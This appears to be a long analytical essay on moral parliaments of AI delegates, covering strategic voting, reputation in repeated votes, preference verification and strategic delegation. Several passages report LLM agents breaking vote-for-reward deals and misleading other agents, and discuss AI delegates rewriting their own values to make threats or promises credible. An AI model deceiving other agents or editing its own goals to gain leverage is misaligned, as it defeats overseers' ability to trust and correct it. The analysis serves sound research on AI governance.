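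Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan (2023), in *Auction-Based Scheduling*, came closer to Nash voting by giving each goal a fixed budget to bid from, but they computed the strategies with algorithms instead of training delegates. Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting*, trained up to 1,703 voters to divide a fixed number of tokens among public projects. The trained voters compromised by moving towards cheaper projects. However, each voter was rewarded for the tokens it gave to winning projects it favoured, so it earned nothing from a favourite that won without its help. Voters therefore had a reason to back likely winners, whereas a delegate interested only in the outcome would not. Each simulation also covered a single election, so voters had no later vote to save tokens for.

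Experiments with language models have mostly tested discussion rather than voting budgets, and a common problem in them is too much agreement. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes an "AI Council" whose members evaluate policies from assigned value perspectives. When the same model played every member, they tended to choose the same option regardless of their assigned values. In a child welfare scenario, using a different model for each perspective lowered the concentration of first choices from 70.9% to 46.1%. Better prompts alone did not lower it as much.

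Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave language models the answers that members of 100 human groups had held before discussing a logic puzzle. In the two most closely matched comparisons, the models reached full consensus more often than the people did, by about 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. The models' agreement did not indicate that they had found the right answer.

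Agreement can also favour one moral view. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of identical models discussed moral dilemmas for six rounds and were then more willing to approve of breaking moral norms than the same model was alone. If delegates in a parliament shifted the same way, No Pork's delegates might give up their prohibition without being outvoted.

Ouwerx and colleagues anticipated a similar problem in their design for a parliament of language models. To keep delegates from becoming "people pleasers", they give a delegate that rewrites an answer the bonus for winning only if the new version still fits its own theory well enough.

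Language models do not always move towards agreement when they vote. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), ten open-source models proposed rules, argued for them and voted on one another's proposals. The models formed alliances without being told to, and sometimes betrayed their allies.

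## Does a reputation among delegates keep their votes sincere?

Delegates in a standing parliament meet again, so one that cheats may suffer for it later, but only if the others can tell that it cheated. If Human Welfare promises to vote for the linguine and then votes for the pie, anyone who can read the ballots knows that it broke its word. But if Relief ranks a football stadium above a school to help the hospital win, its ballot looks exactly like the sincere ballot of a delegate that prefers stadiums to schools.

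### Keeping a promise about the linguine

Under random ballot, all four blocs do better if everyone votes for the linguine, but Human Welfare can gain by agreeing to this deal and then breaking it. Suppose Kira's parliament holds the same vote every evening with public ballots. The blocs agree that if any bloc breaks the deal, everyone will vote for their own favourite from then on.

Human Welfare gets 0.80 each evening while the deal lasts. If it votes for the pie instead, it gets 0.88 once and 0.64 every evening afterwards. Its discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values the next dinner relative to tonight's. Keeping the deal is worth 0.80/(1 − δ) in total, and breaking it is worth 0.88 + 0.64δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

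δ ≥ (0.88 − 0.80) / (0.88 − 0.64) = 1/3.

| Bloc | Keeps the deal | Breaks it, first evening | Every evening after that | Keeps the deal if δ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| No Pork | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Animal Welfare | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Vertebrate Welfare isn't in the table because the linguine is its favourite. Human Welfare is the hardest to hold to the deal, because it can move the most ballots and loses the least when the deal ends.

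A discount factor of one third is a low threshold. A delegate that cares equally about every dinner, but thinks there is only an even chance that the parliament will meet again, has a discount factor of one half. At that level the punishment can last a single evening, because Human Welfare loses 0.16 in one evening of voting for favourites, twice what it gained by cheating.

The threat of punishment stops working if everyone knows which dinner is the last. Nobody can punish a broken promise after the final vote, so every bloc will vote for its favourite that evening. That leaves the blocs with no deal to protect the evening before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier dinner.

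High stakes weaken the threat too, so a reputation protects routine decisions much better than important ones. If one dinner matters ten times as much as an ordinary one, Human Welfare gains 0.80 by breaking the deal that evening, while its later losses stay the same. It then keeps the deal only if its discount factor is at least five sixths. For a dinner that matters a hundred times as much, the discount factor must be at least 0.98.

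The ballots that this threat protects are mostly insincere, since three of the four blocs are voting for a dish that isn't their favourite.

A similar threat could protect a promise to vote sincerely, provided the blocs know one another's values. Suppose Relief and Learning have 50 seats each under the Borda count, and each values its own favourite at 1, the other's at 0.5 and the stadium at 0. Sincere voting gives each an average of 0.75. Relief gets 1 by burying the school, but only 0.50 once Learning buries the hospital in return, so it keeps the promise if its discount factor is at least one half. But Relief could say that it now prefers the stadium to the school, and Learning would need a way to tell whether this was true.

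### The folk theorem and its drawback

The linguine deal is an instance of the folk theorem, which got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Each participant in a repeated game has a floor, the payoff that the others cannot push it below however they act. The theorem states that if participants care enough about the future, almost any pattern of outcomes that keeps everyone above their floor can be an equilibrium. (With three or more participants, a mild technical condition also applies.)

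Under random ballot, a bloc's floor at this dinner is its share of the seats. No Pork can always vote for the curry, which then wins 20% of the time, and the worst the others can do is vote for the pie. Its floor is therefore 0.20, far below the 0.54 it gets when every bloc votes for its favourite. Under plurality, every floor is zero because no bloc has a majority.

But a threat that sustains a fair compromise can also sustain a deal against a minority. Suppose Animal Welfare counts deaths, so it ranks the linguine last and values the pie, its second choice, at 0.8. With no deal, it gets 0.62. The other three blocs can agree to vote for the linguine every evening. Human Welfare then gets 0.72 instead of 0.64, and it keeps to the deal if its discount factor is at least one half. The linguine wins nine evenings out of ten, and Animal Welfare gets 0.10, its floor.

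Animal Welfare's ten delegates cannot threaten the others, because they are already voting for their favourite and the others don't need their votes. The folk theorem gives no reason to expect the deal that includes everyone rather than the one that leaves Animal Welfare out, and voting for favourites forever is also an equilibrium. If the value systems in the parliament never change, the same bloc could be left out every time.

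### Lies that look like opinions

Punishment gets harder when delegates see only indirect signs of what the others did, which game theorists call imperfect monitoring. Suppose the ballots are secret and the parliament announces only the winning dish. If Human Welfare breaks the linguine deal, the others find out only when the pie wins, which happens 40% of the time. The discount factor Human Welfare needs to keep the deal rises from one third to five ninths.

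In this case a pie is still proof of cheating. If a malfunctioning delegate could also cause a pie, the blocs would sometimes punish a bloc that had kept its word. They would then have to choose between ending good deals by accident and forgiving some real cheats.

A delegate that misreports its preferences leaves weaker evidence. The bloc discussed earlier cares strongly about half of all issues. Without a rule limiting strong claims, the other delegates could only track how often it makes them. If they punished any bloc that claimed to care strongly on 15 or more issues out of 20, they would wrongly punish this bloc about 2% of the time when it was honest, and catch it only about 13% of the time if it exaggerated its rate to 60%. A patient liar can stay under any such limit. For most moral views, nobody knows the honest rate.

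### When honest delegates lie to protect their reputation

Concern for reputation can make delegates misreport. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) summarises a 2001 result by the economist Stephen Morris. When advisers care enough about their reputations, they can end up passing on no information because they are tempted to say what makes them look good.

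For example, this could happen in a parliament when Animal Welfare's delegates study whether a fishing method hurts fish. Honest delegates would find harm half the time, but the other blocs think there is an even chance that these delegates are biased and will report harm whatever they find. If the delegates report harm, the other blocs lower the probability that they are honest from one half to one third. If the delegates report no harm, the other blocs become certain that they are honest, because biased delegates would never report that.

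If a far more important vote on farming is coming next week, an honest delegate that found harm has reason to report none now, so that the others will believe it then. If every honest delegate did this, the others could tell from the reports which delegates were biased, but they would learn nothing about the fish.

Reputation can push votes in other directions too. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) explain that, in theory, committee members who are unsure of their own competence tend to agree with the group, since a lone dissenter who turns out wrong looks foolish. Members who know how good their judgement is may instead take unexpected positions to look clever. Gilat Levy showed in 2007 that publishing individual votes makes such members go against expectations more often. Keeping votes secret doesn't solve the problem. Iaryczower and colleagues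 note that Levy also found that reputation can lead members to vote strategically when votes are secret.

### Sincere votes in Congress

Members of the US Congress vote in public alongside the same colleagues for years, but they care most about their reputation with voters at home. In 1956, the House of Representatives considered a bill to provide federal money for school buildings, and the Powell amendment would have denied that money to segregated schools. Adding the amendment would turn Southern members against the whole bill, so a member who wanted both school aid and desegregation had a strategic reason to vote against an amendment they supported.

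In *Farquharson and Fenno*, Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985) observe that some legislators apparently voted strategically, while others who were equally able to do so did not. They explain the difference by the fact that legislators answer to both the chamber and their district. A strategic vote may help in the chamber but lose the legislator support in a district where voters care about the position itself, so the choice depends on what the legislator believes about opinion in both places.

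In a model by Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo, legislators care about both the resulting policy and how they themselves voted. *Sincere Versus Sophisticated Voting When Legislators Vote Sequentially* (2011) restates their earlier result that if members can change their votes after seeing everyone else's, as in real legislatures, the only possible equilibrium is one where all of them vote as if their own ballot could not decide the policy. If members voted one after another in a fixed order, an option would win exactly when a majority preferred it as policy, and strategic voting would become common. A parliament's builder could therefore change how often delegates vote strategically by changing when ballots become final.

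*Messaging, policy and "credible" votes* (2022) fits the first result. It compared House members' votes when a policy change was a real prospect with their votes when it was not, and found their voting patterns highly stable. But Martin, a political scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, examined every civil rights roll call from the 83rd to the 102nd Congress and found that the other chamber and the Supreme Court strongly constrained how members voted. Members who cared only about taking positions would have had no reason to consider what either would do.

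An outsider may also be unable to tell a strategic voting record from a sincere one. Austen-Smith (1987), in *Sophisticated sincerity*, showed that if legislators know one another's preferences and set the agenda themselves, their strategic votes on amendments look the same as sincere ones, because they have already acted strategically in choosing what to propose. In a parliament where delegates propose motions, a long record of sincere-looking votes would therefore be weak evidence of sincerity.

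Congress is also an imperfect guide because one member among 435 seldom decides a vote, and so can usually take a position without affecting the result. Each of Kira's four blocs can change the result on some evenings. Her delegates also have no voters at home to answer to, unless the people who oversee the AI take on that role.

### Published debates at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, offers a test of what happens when members learn that outsiders will read their words. It has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any meeting. They first discuss policy, starting from the chair's proposal, and then vote. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to write the minutes, and most members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993 they learned that transcripts still existed, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after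 five years. The votes were already public, so the change affected only the privacy of the discussion.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared meetings from 1989 to 1997, before and after the change. After it, members were less likely to voice disagreement with the proposals of the chairman, Alan Greenspan, even after accounting for economic conditions. Their votes did not change. Members also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it. If honesty is measured by whether members vote as they speak, as one might measure it in delegates, the committee became more honest, but it did so because members voiced fewer objections.

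Hansen and colleagues measured the change in the transcripts, using four years on each side and the 19 members serving at the time. In the policy discussion, the average member spoke about 30% more words but made 15.7% fewer statements and asked 29.4% fewer questions, as the meetings moved towards prepared speeches.

The economy also changed over those years, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with members who had about 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system. In the policy discussion, the newer members cut back their statements and questions more, and their language suggested less dissent. But they also brought more data to meetings and raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy. Other members, especially Greenspan, took up their topics more often than before. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better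 preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. A study summarised by The Living Library also found that publication had no effect of its own on how much members used reasoned arguments.

Iaryczower and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They confirm that disagreement fell after the change, by about 10 percentage points among governors based in Washington, who had disagreed with the chair's policy 29% of the time, and by less among presidents of the regional banks. But they also estimated how often members would have recommended the right policy with and without concern for their reputations. They found that publication led to more correct recommendations in recessions and fewer in booms, with a net gain overall, mainly because members suppressed their own policy biases to look competent and impartial.

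That benefit doesn't carry over to a moral parliament. Interest-rate decisions have a right answer of a sort, which later data on the economy help to reveal, and a member's leaning towards high or low rates makes it harder to find. A moral parliament's delegates are there to represent their leanings. A No Pork delegate that played down its objection to pork to seem reasonable would be failing at its job.

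Committee members also use something like the punishment that kept Human Welfare to its promise, but against dissent. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras et al., 2026) finds that members who dissent have much less influence on policy at later meetings, which discourages dissent. Unresolved disagreements are mostly settled in the chair's favor. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) reports that the chair's preferred rate change passes almost one for one into the decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. So repeated meetings can enforce agreement with a leader as easily as they enforce promises.

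### Agents that hold elections

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that groups of five language-model agents played for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pool, which grew by 60% and was then split equally among the five. An agent got back only 0.32 of each token it contributed, so it earned most by giving nothing while the others gave. In most versions, one agent was manager, saw everyone's contribution, and could spend tokens to reward or punish. The group elected a manager by plurality every five rounds. Agents could make public promises and send one another private messages, including offers of rewards for votes.

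Of the private vote-for-reward deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from start to finish, agents kept only 18%. Voters broke 39%, and managers broke 33%. Public messages increased contributions more than private ones did. In groups without a manager, agents contributed something in 59% of turns with no communication, 70% with private messages alone, and 92% with public messages.

Some models, but not all, were also more honest when punishment was visible. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 never promised noticeably more than they gave. When punished agents didn't learn who had punished them, the three did so in 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of cases, respectively. Qwen Plus misled the others about 21% of the time in both conditions.

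Elections did little to hold managers to account. Single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Some agents opposed the manager, but they split their votes among several challengers, as Kira's smaller blocs do under plurality.

These results are a weak guide to reputation in a standing parliament. The game had no system for recording who had kept their word, and an agent had at most four elections to punish a broken deal. Seyedin and colleagues also told every agent to maximise its own earnings, whereas a delegate would represent a value system. They ran each setup only two to five times, reported no margins of error, and used models that stronger ones have since replaced.

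### Records, copies and replacements

AI delegates differ from legislators and central bankers in ways that affect reputation, though there is little direct evidence about any of these differences. Most obviously, a parliament can keep a record of every ballot, promise and message, and delegates can search all of it before each vote. They can then punish any broken public promise if they choose to.

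A complete record can also expose some hidden lies. When Relief buries the school in a three-way vote, its average payoff rises by 0.25. Suppose the parliament later votes on the school and the stadium alone. If Relief now votes for the school, comparing the two ballots reveals the reversal. To stay consistent, Relief must vote for the stadium, which gives the stadium an even chance and lowers Relief's average payoff by 0.25, exactly what the lie gained. Lying therefore raises Relief's total payoff only if the three-way vote comes up more often than the two-way vote. But this check works only if the same options come up again, and a delegate can always say that circumstances have changed.

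Keeping full records may also move the real discussion into private conversations. Hansen and colleagues quote Laurence Meyer, a former governor, who recalled that the chairman visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain how he was leaning. Delegates that can send one another unrecorded messages could do the same, and the published debate would be mostly for show.

Human Welfare's 40 delegates would probably be copies of one model, so a broken promise by one would be evidence about all of them, and the bloc would have a strong reason to make its delegates keep their promises. But the other three blocs might run on the same model with different instructions. If delegates blamed the model, No Pork would lose trust because of something Human Welfare did, and Human Welfare would suffer only part of the damage from its own cheating.

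The same model might also sit in many parliaments. If it sat in ten, and breaking the linguine deal in one ended such deals in all of them, Human Welfare would need a discount factor of only about 0.05 to keep the deal. But it could break all ten deals on the same evening, which would gain it ten times as much and raise the required discount factor back to one third.

Retraining or replacing a delegate can end its reputation. Seyedin and colleagues caution that their findings describe particular versions of the models, and a delegate's record is likewise evidence about the version that made it. If a new version starts with a clean record, a bloc with a bad reputation gains from an upgrade. The other blocs could refuse to trust new delegates until they had proved themselves, but that would also penalise honest blocs whose delegates had just been replaced.

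If everyone knows when the delegates will be replaced, the delegates have no reputation to protect in their last vote, unless the other blocs hold the new delegates to the old ones' promises. In that case, a delegate that cares about its value system rather than about itself has reason to keep its word until it is replaced. The other blocs could justify holding a new delegate to those promises only if it was likely to behave like the old one, or if the promises bound it in some other way, for instance in code.

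## What changes if delegates' preferences can be read and checked?

Relief can bury the school because its ballot is the parliament's only evidence of what Relief prefers. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem likewise assumes that a voter may submit any ranking, whatever its real one, and that nobody checks. If the builder could read the delegates' real preferences, the parliament could apply the voting rule to those preferences directly, without ballots.

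The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would still apply to the voting rule. For some combinations of preferences, a delegate would still benefit from submitting a false ranking, but no delegate could submit one. MacAskill and his co-authors argued that a theory's ranking cannot be misreported because the decision-maker already knows it, and reading the delegates' preferences would make this true of delegates that are running software as well. Variance voting is one version of this idea, since the program computes each theory's votes from predicted scores.

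Reading delegates' preferences also prevents insincere votes that would improve the result. Under plurality, No Pork could no longer vote insincerely to spare Kira the pie. A builder who can read preferences should therefore pick a rule that works well on sincere rankings, and can ignore how easily voters could have exploited it. The Borda count would elect the linguine, and Human Welfare could no longer defeat it by ranking it below its true place in the altered profile, where that tactic would otherwise work.

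### When checks catch only some lies

Reading delegates' preferences perfectly is a demanding requirement. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied a weaker condition in which the messages an agent can send depend on its true characteristics, so it can tell some lies but not others.

Such partial checks can produce a system that gives the right result only when some delegates lie. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues illustrate this in *Mechanism Design* with an example adapted from Green and Laffont, which might work as follows in a parliament. Delegates have mild, strong or absolute objections to a motion, and a check stops them from overstating an objection by more than one step. The builder wants to give a veto only to strong and absolute objectors. If the parliament grants a veto to anyone who reports a strong objection, mild objectors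 will exaggerate by one step and get one too. If it grants a veto only to those who report an absolute objection, strong objectors can exaggerate to get one, but mild objectors can't. The right delegates then hold the vetoes, but the record overstates the strong objectors' objections.

Limiting the size of lies does not help ordinary voting rules. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds even if a voter can lie only by swapping two neighbouring options in their true ranking.

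If no voter can ever gain by swapping two neighbours in their true ranking, no voter can gain by submitting any other false ranking. Any false ranking can be reached from the true one by swapping neighbours, without swapping the same pair twice. If one of these swaps changes the winner from A to B, it must be the swap that moves B above A, since otherwise a voter who really held one of those two rankings would gain by submitting the other. That pair swaps only once, so the true ranking places A above B. Every change of winner along the way is therefore worse for the voter. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule that meets this condition and has at least three possible winners is a dictatorship.

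A check that catches only gross misrepresentation therefore doesn't protect against strategic voting. The false rankings that worked at Kira's dinner all involved small changes. No Pork swapped the curry and the linguine, and Human Welfare also swapped them to bury the linguine.

Checks that might catch any lie do better. Caragiannis and colleagues describe a committee member who once wrote a private e-mail that contradicts the ranking he now wants to submit, and who has to weigh the chance that it leaks. Suppose every delegate receives a payment P, and one that the check catches lying loses P and pays a fine F. If the check catches a lie with probability q, a lie that would gain the delegate G does not pay when

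G ≤ q · (P + F).

Human Welfare values the pie at 1 and the linguine at 0.8, so it gains 0.2 by burying the linguine. To remove this incentive, the payments P and F must add up to at least 2 if the check catches one lie in ten, and at least 20 if it catches one in a hundred. Even the smaller total is twice the difference in value between Human Welfare's best and worst dinners. As long as every lie runs some risk of discovery, large enough payments can make honesty the best choice under any voting rule.

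Delegates have no use for money, so a parliament would have to punish false ballots by taking away influence. Ignoring the false ballots can be too mild a penalty. In the altered profile, without Human Welfare's ballots, the linguine wins with 90 Borda points to the curry's 60 and the pie's 30. Human Welfare would also have got the linguine by voting sincerely. It loses nothing if its false ballots are detected and gains 0.2 if they aren't, so the penalty must extend to later sittings.

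*Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) studies a principal who gives an agent a test that it passes with a probability depending on its true type. In this model, as the tests improve, the principal's best mechanism moves continuously from the one it would use without checking to one that captures the entire surplus.

### How much checking a rule needs

Checking every delegate on every question may take a lot of work. In *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2018) study how little verification is needed to replace payments as the incentive to report truthfully under a given rule. Some rules need very little verification.

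*Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2015) starts with voters who each want a facility built as close to them as possible. The rule that minimises the longest distance between any voter and the facility puts it halfway between the two outermost voters. Kira's parliament could use the same rule to choose how much of her income to give away. If the lowest figure any delegate favours is 10% and the highest is 50%, she gives 30%. The delegate at 10% would gain by claiming to favour 0%, which would lower the result to 25%.

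The parliament can prevent this by checking only the two extreme delegates. If either has lied, it discards that report and applies the rule to the rest. The delegates in between don't affect the result, and any that lies to become an extreme will be checked. If the check catches a delegate at 10%, the parliament discards its report, which was the lowest, and the result moves away from 10%.

The general method works for any set of options. Every voter scores every option, and each option's chance of winning is proportional to its total score raised to some power ℓ. To run this lottery, the rule draws an option together with ℓ voters whose scores support it, then checks only those voters. If any of them lied, the rule throws out the liars' scores and draws again, so the odds depend only on the truthful voters. With m options, checking (ln m)/ε voters is enough, however many vote, to secure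 at least 1 − ε of the highest possible total score and leave voters almost nothing to gain by lying. Without checks, no truthful rule can guarantee more than 1/m of the highest total, which drawing an option at random achieves.

For three dishes and ε = 0.1, the method checks 11 delegates. If Vertebrate Welfare values the curry at 0.5, the total scores in Kira's parliament are 86 for the linguine, 45 for the curry and 40 for the pie, and the linguine wins about 99.9% of the time. With a thousand options, the method would check only 69 delegates.

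This saves little in a parliament of four blocs, where four checks cover everybody if each bloc's delegates are copies. It would matter more on a site like Habermolt, where each agent represents a different person. The check must also confirm scores, which are harder to confirm than rankings. Moral theories have no common unit, so if No Pork scored the curry at 1,000 instead of 1, no fact about its values would show the larger number to be false.

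### What there is to read in a trained delegate

A delegate built from a language model has at least a written instruction that anyone can read. But the instruction shows only what the builder asked for, and small differences in its wording can change how the model votes.

In *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic voted on behalf of 100 invented Americans, each described in a short biography. In one condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the other, it estimated how each result would affect the person over time, and the votes followed from those estimates. Support for eating less meat for the sake of the environment was 69% when GPT-4o predicted votes and 100% when it judged people's interests with weight on the long term. For GPT-4o mini, support for higher tariffs fell from 64% to 3%. On contested questions,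 the second method tended to move votes towards the position the model took when it wasn't representing anyone. These are older models, but the experiment shows why a delegate may not have a single preference that a check could find.

A parliament could infer preferences from what a delegate does instead. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator who offers people incentives to choose greener options and estimates each person's type from their choices. A person can imitate another type, but only by choosing as that type would. A delegate that lies in this way must therefore give up choices it prefers, as Relief did when it had to keep voting for the stadium, but it can still benefit from lying if the gains are large enough.

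Reading values directly from a network's internal workings would avoid both problems. As of 2026, researchers have no reliable method for doing this with large language models.

### Honest delegates with convenient values

Even if the parliament could read every delegate's preferences perfectly, people would still decide what the delegates are like. A bloc's backers are the people who appoint, train or edit its delegates.

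If the backers of Vertebrate Welfare send delegates that share their ranking, plurality gives Kira the pie. If they train delegates that truly rank the lentil curry first, the curry wins, and the backers get their second choice instead of their last. These delegates pass every check because they do prefer the curry. Human Welfare's backers can do the same under the Borda count in the altered profile by training delegates that sincerely rank the linguine last.

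Economists call it strategic delegation when people send a delegate whose preferences differ from their own to get a better outcome. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining. The usual example is a negotiator who gets a better deal because he is harder to please than the people who sent him. *Strategic delegation and voting rules* (Harstad, 2010) showed that the voting rule determines which kind of difference in preferences is worth choosing.

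In Harstad's model, districts choose delegates who decide on a shared project and on who pays for it. A reluctant delegate gets better terms because the others have to offer more to win his support. An enthusiastic delegate accepts less, so he is more likely to join the majority coalition, which can make everyone outside it pay. Districts send enthusiastic delegates when a small majority is enough to pass a proposal, but reluctant ones when it needs a large majority, because few districts are then left outside to exploit. In a 2008 draft, Harstad points out that this fits the European Union, where the Council decides by unanimity or large majorities and has a reputation for being more cautious than the Commission and the Parliament.

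In this model, faithful delegates would select the right projects under unanimity, but strategically chosen delegates block too many. This is a problem for Newberry and Ord's parliament, which relies on delegates bargaining to reach a compromise, because if delegates bargain well, their backers have reason to make them stubborn.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that people can gain by misreporting their goals to learning programs that act for them. Each program pursues whatever goal its user gives it and adjusts to what the other programs have done. In one example, two firms each have production costs of 1/2 per unit and report their costs to their own programs. If both tell the truth, each earns 1/36. If one firm claims costs of 3/8 instead, its program produces more, the rival's program responds by producing less, and the firm's real profit rises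 to 1/32. When both firms can misreport, both claim costs of 2/5 in equilibrium. They then produce more than they would if both told the truth, and each earns only 1/50.

Related work on auctions found that users gain by lying to their own learning agents in a second-price auction, even though honest bidding is a dominant strategy for anyone who bids directly. The agents respond to one another over time, so a user's false instruction changes how the others play. A strategy-proof rule may therefore stop being strategy-proof for people who take part through learning agents.

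### The theorem applies to the backers

If the parliament can read delegates' preferences perfectly, each group of backers effectively votes by choosing its delegates' ranking. The parliament reads these rankings and the voting rule picks a winner from them, so the backers are in the same position as voters under the original rule. If at least three options can win and the rule is deterministic and not dictatorial, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that some backers will sometimes do better with delegates whose ranking differs from their own.

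The argument still holds if the delegates don't submit rankings. They might bargain for a week, compute their votes from predicted scores, or vote in rounds. As long as the backers' choices of delegates together determine the outcome, the process is a game form, and Gibbard's theorem applies. Unless one group of backers can force any outcome it likes, at least one group will sometimes need to predict which delegates the others are sending to know which ones it should send.

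Checking the delegates more closely cannot show whether their preferences match their backers' views, because the delegates are not lying. The parliament would have to check the backers. If a delegate represents a moral theory with a published statement, the parliament could compare the two. For example, Newberry and Ord's Vertebrate Welfare permits only the linguine, so a delegate that preferred the curry would not match it. The parliament could not do this for people's private values, which have no published text.

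### When a distorted delegate does not pay

The backers' advantage depends on knowing what their delegates will vote on. Suppose they must appoint delegates permanently, and the pie is on the menu only some evenings. On the other evenings, Kira's parliament chooses between the linguine and the curry. The linguine would win those votes by 70 to 30 if the Vertebrate Welfare delegates were faithful, but the curry would win by 60 to 40 if they truly preferred it.

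Suppose the backers value the linguine at 1, the curry at c and the pie at 0, and let p be the share of evenings with pie. Sending distorted delegates gains the backers c when the pie is on the menu and loses them 1 − c when it isn't, so it benefits them only if p is greater than 1 − c. The pie must appear on more than half of the evenings if c = 0.5, and on more than nine in ten if c = 0.1.

The backers could get around this by training delegates that prefer the curry only when the pie is available. Reading preferences does help here, because a parliament that can see how a delegate would rank the dishes on every menu can refuse one whose preference between two dishes depends on whether a third is on offer. Any remaining distortion must then be the same every evening, and the backers have to accept its results.

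Fixing delegates before the issues are known does not always remove the incentive to choose biased ones. In Harstad's model, districts choose their delegates before anyone knows how valuable the project will be, and they still choose biased ones because having a delegate who is harder or easier to please benefits them on average. Not knowing which options will come up next protects a parliament only if the delegates' backers also can't tell which kind of bias usually helps them.

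Harstad's draft describes two other conditions that discourage districts from choosing biased delegates. In the first, delegates only vote yes or no on a project and cannot exchange payments. A biased delegate then never benefits the district, as one would expect from a choice between two options. In the second, the delegate also makes decisions at home. A minister chosen for his stubbornness abroad will be stubborn about local projects too, so if enough local decisions depend on him, voters prefer someone who shares their views. A parliament of AI delegates could create the second condition by requiring each person to use the same agent in parliament and for their own affairs.

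In Kira's case there may be no backers. She has no stake in Vertebrate Welfare winning beyond the credence she gives it, so she has little reason to train its delegates to be cunning. The danger is that, because she likes pork pie, she will adjust the delegates until they approve of eating it.

### Manipulating whose values count

Backers who want a different result can also change who has a seat. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) looks at AI systems that act on the combined values of a society. He defines manipulation as any action that shifts those combined values in a direction the actor prefers. Insincere voting is one way to do this. Baum sorts the others by whether they affect who counts, how the system learns each person's values, or how it combines them, and by whether they occur in the system's design or its use.

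| What the manipulation changes | In the design | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Include only allies | Kill rivals |
| How the system learns values | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| How it combines them | Draw voting districts to suit one side | None listed |

The most extreme danger arises if an AI follows the values of everyone currently alive. A country that loses the race to build it could then still determine its values by killing the people of the country that won. A milder danger is that, if AI systems count as members of society, whoever can run the most copies can outvote everybody else.

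Seats that follow Kira's credences are safe from both, since killing vegetarians does not make vegetarianism less plausible. But a designer can still change the profile with a loaded question, without altering any ballot or delegate. Animal Welfare's delegates might rank the pie last if asked how much suffering each dish causes, but they would rank the linguine last if asked how many animals died for it. With the second ranking, the linguine ties with the pie, 50 to 50, and is no longer the Condorcet winner.

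No vote can settle these choices, because they determine what the vote will be. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) concludes that designers must make them at the start and cannot leave the AI to work them out. Baum's broad definition also counts teaching ethics as manipulation, so the later paper argues that designers need a separate standard for telling good manipulation from bad. One suggestion is to let an AI maximise total well-being and defer to society's values wherever doing so would reduce well-being only slightly. In a parliament of value systems, this would give utilitarianism authority over the parliament, and No Pork's delegates could fairly object that utilitarianism should have to win seats as the other value systems do.

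### Delegates that rewrite their own values

Delegates that can edit themselves can distort their own preferences without their backers' involvement. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an advanced AI might change its own goals to bargain, promise or threaten more effectively. This works only if others can at least partly observe those goals, as they could in a parliament that reads its delegates' preferences.

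Under random ballot, a deal in which every bloc votes for the linguine is unstable because Human Welfare would gain by defecting. The blocs could rescue the deal by changing their own values. If Human Welfare, Animal Welfare and No Pork all rewrite their values so that they like the linguine best, none of them wants to defect, and each gets 0.80 by its old values. But a bloc that changes alone is worse off. If only Human Welfare rewrites its values, the linguine wins 70% of the time and the curry 30%, which is worth 0.56 by its old values, against 0.64 with no deal. Each bloc would therefore want to be sure that the others will change before it changes itself.

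The same ability makes threats credible. Suppose the parliament decides by unanimous consensus and falls back on the lottery over favourites if that fails. Human Welfare would normally accept the linguine. If it edits itself to value the linguine at 0.5, it will really prefer the lottery, which it would then value at 0.55. The other blocs can see this, so they have reason to offer a concession, such as the pie one evening in five. By its old values, Human Welfare then gets 0.84 instead of 0.80.

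No Pork can do this too. If it cuts its own value for the linguine to 0.4, no mixture of the three dishes is better than the lottery for every bloc, so the deal fails. Measured by their old values, Human Welfare is back at 0.64 and No Pork at 0.54. Like the two firms that lied to their own programs, both blocs have made themselves worse off by becoming harder to satisfy.

The parliament could prohibit such edits by comparing each delegate's preferences with the ones it had when it took its seat. That would stop the threats, but it would also stop the three blocs from agreeing to edit their preferences so that they all like the linguine.

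## What changes if delegates can read each other's decision procedures?

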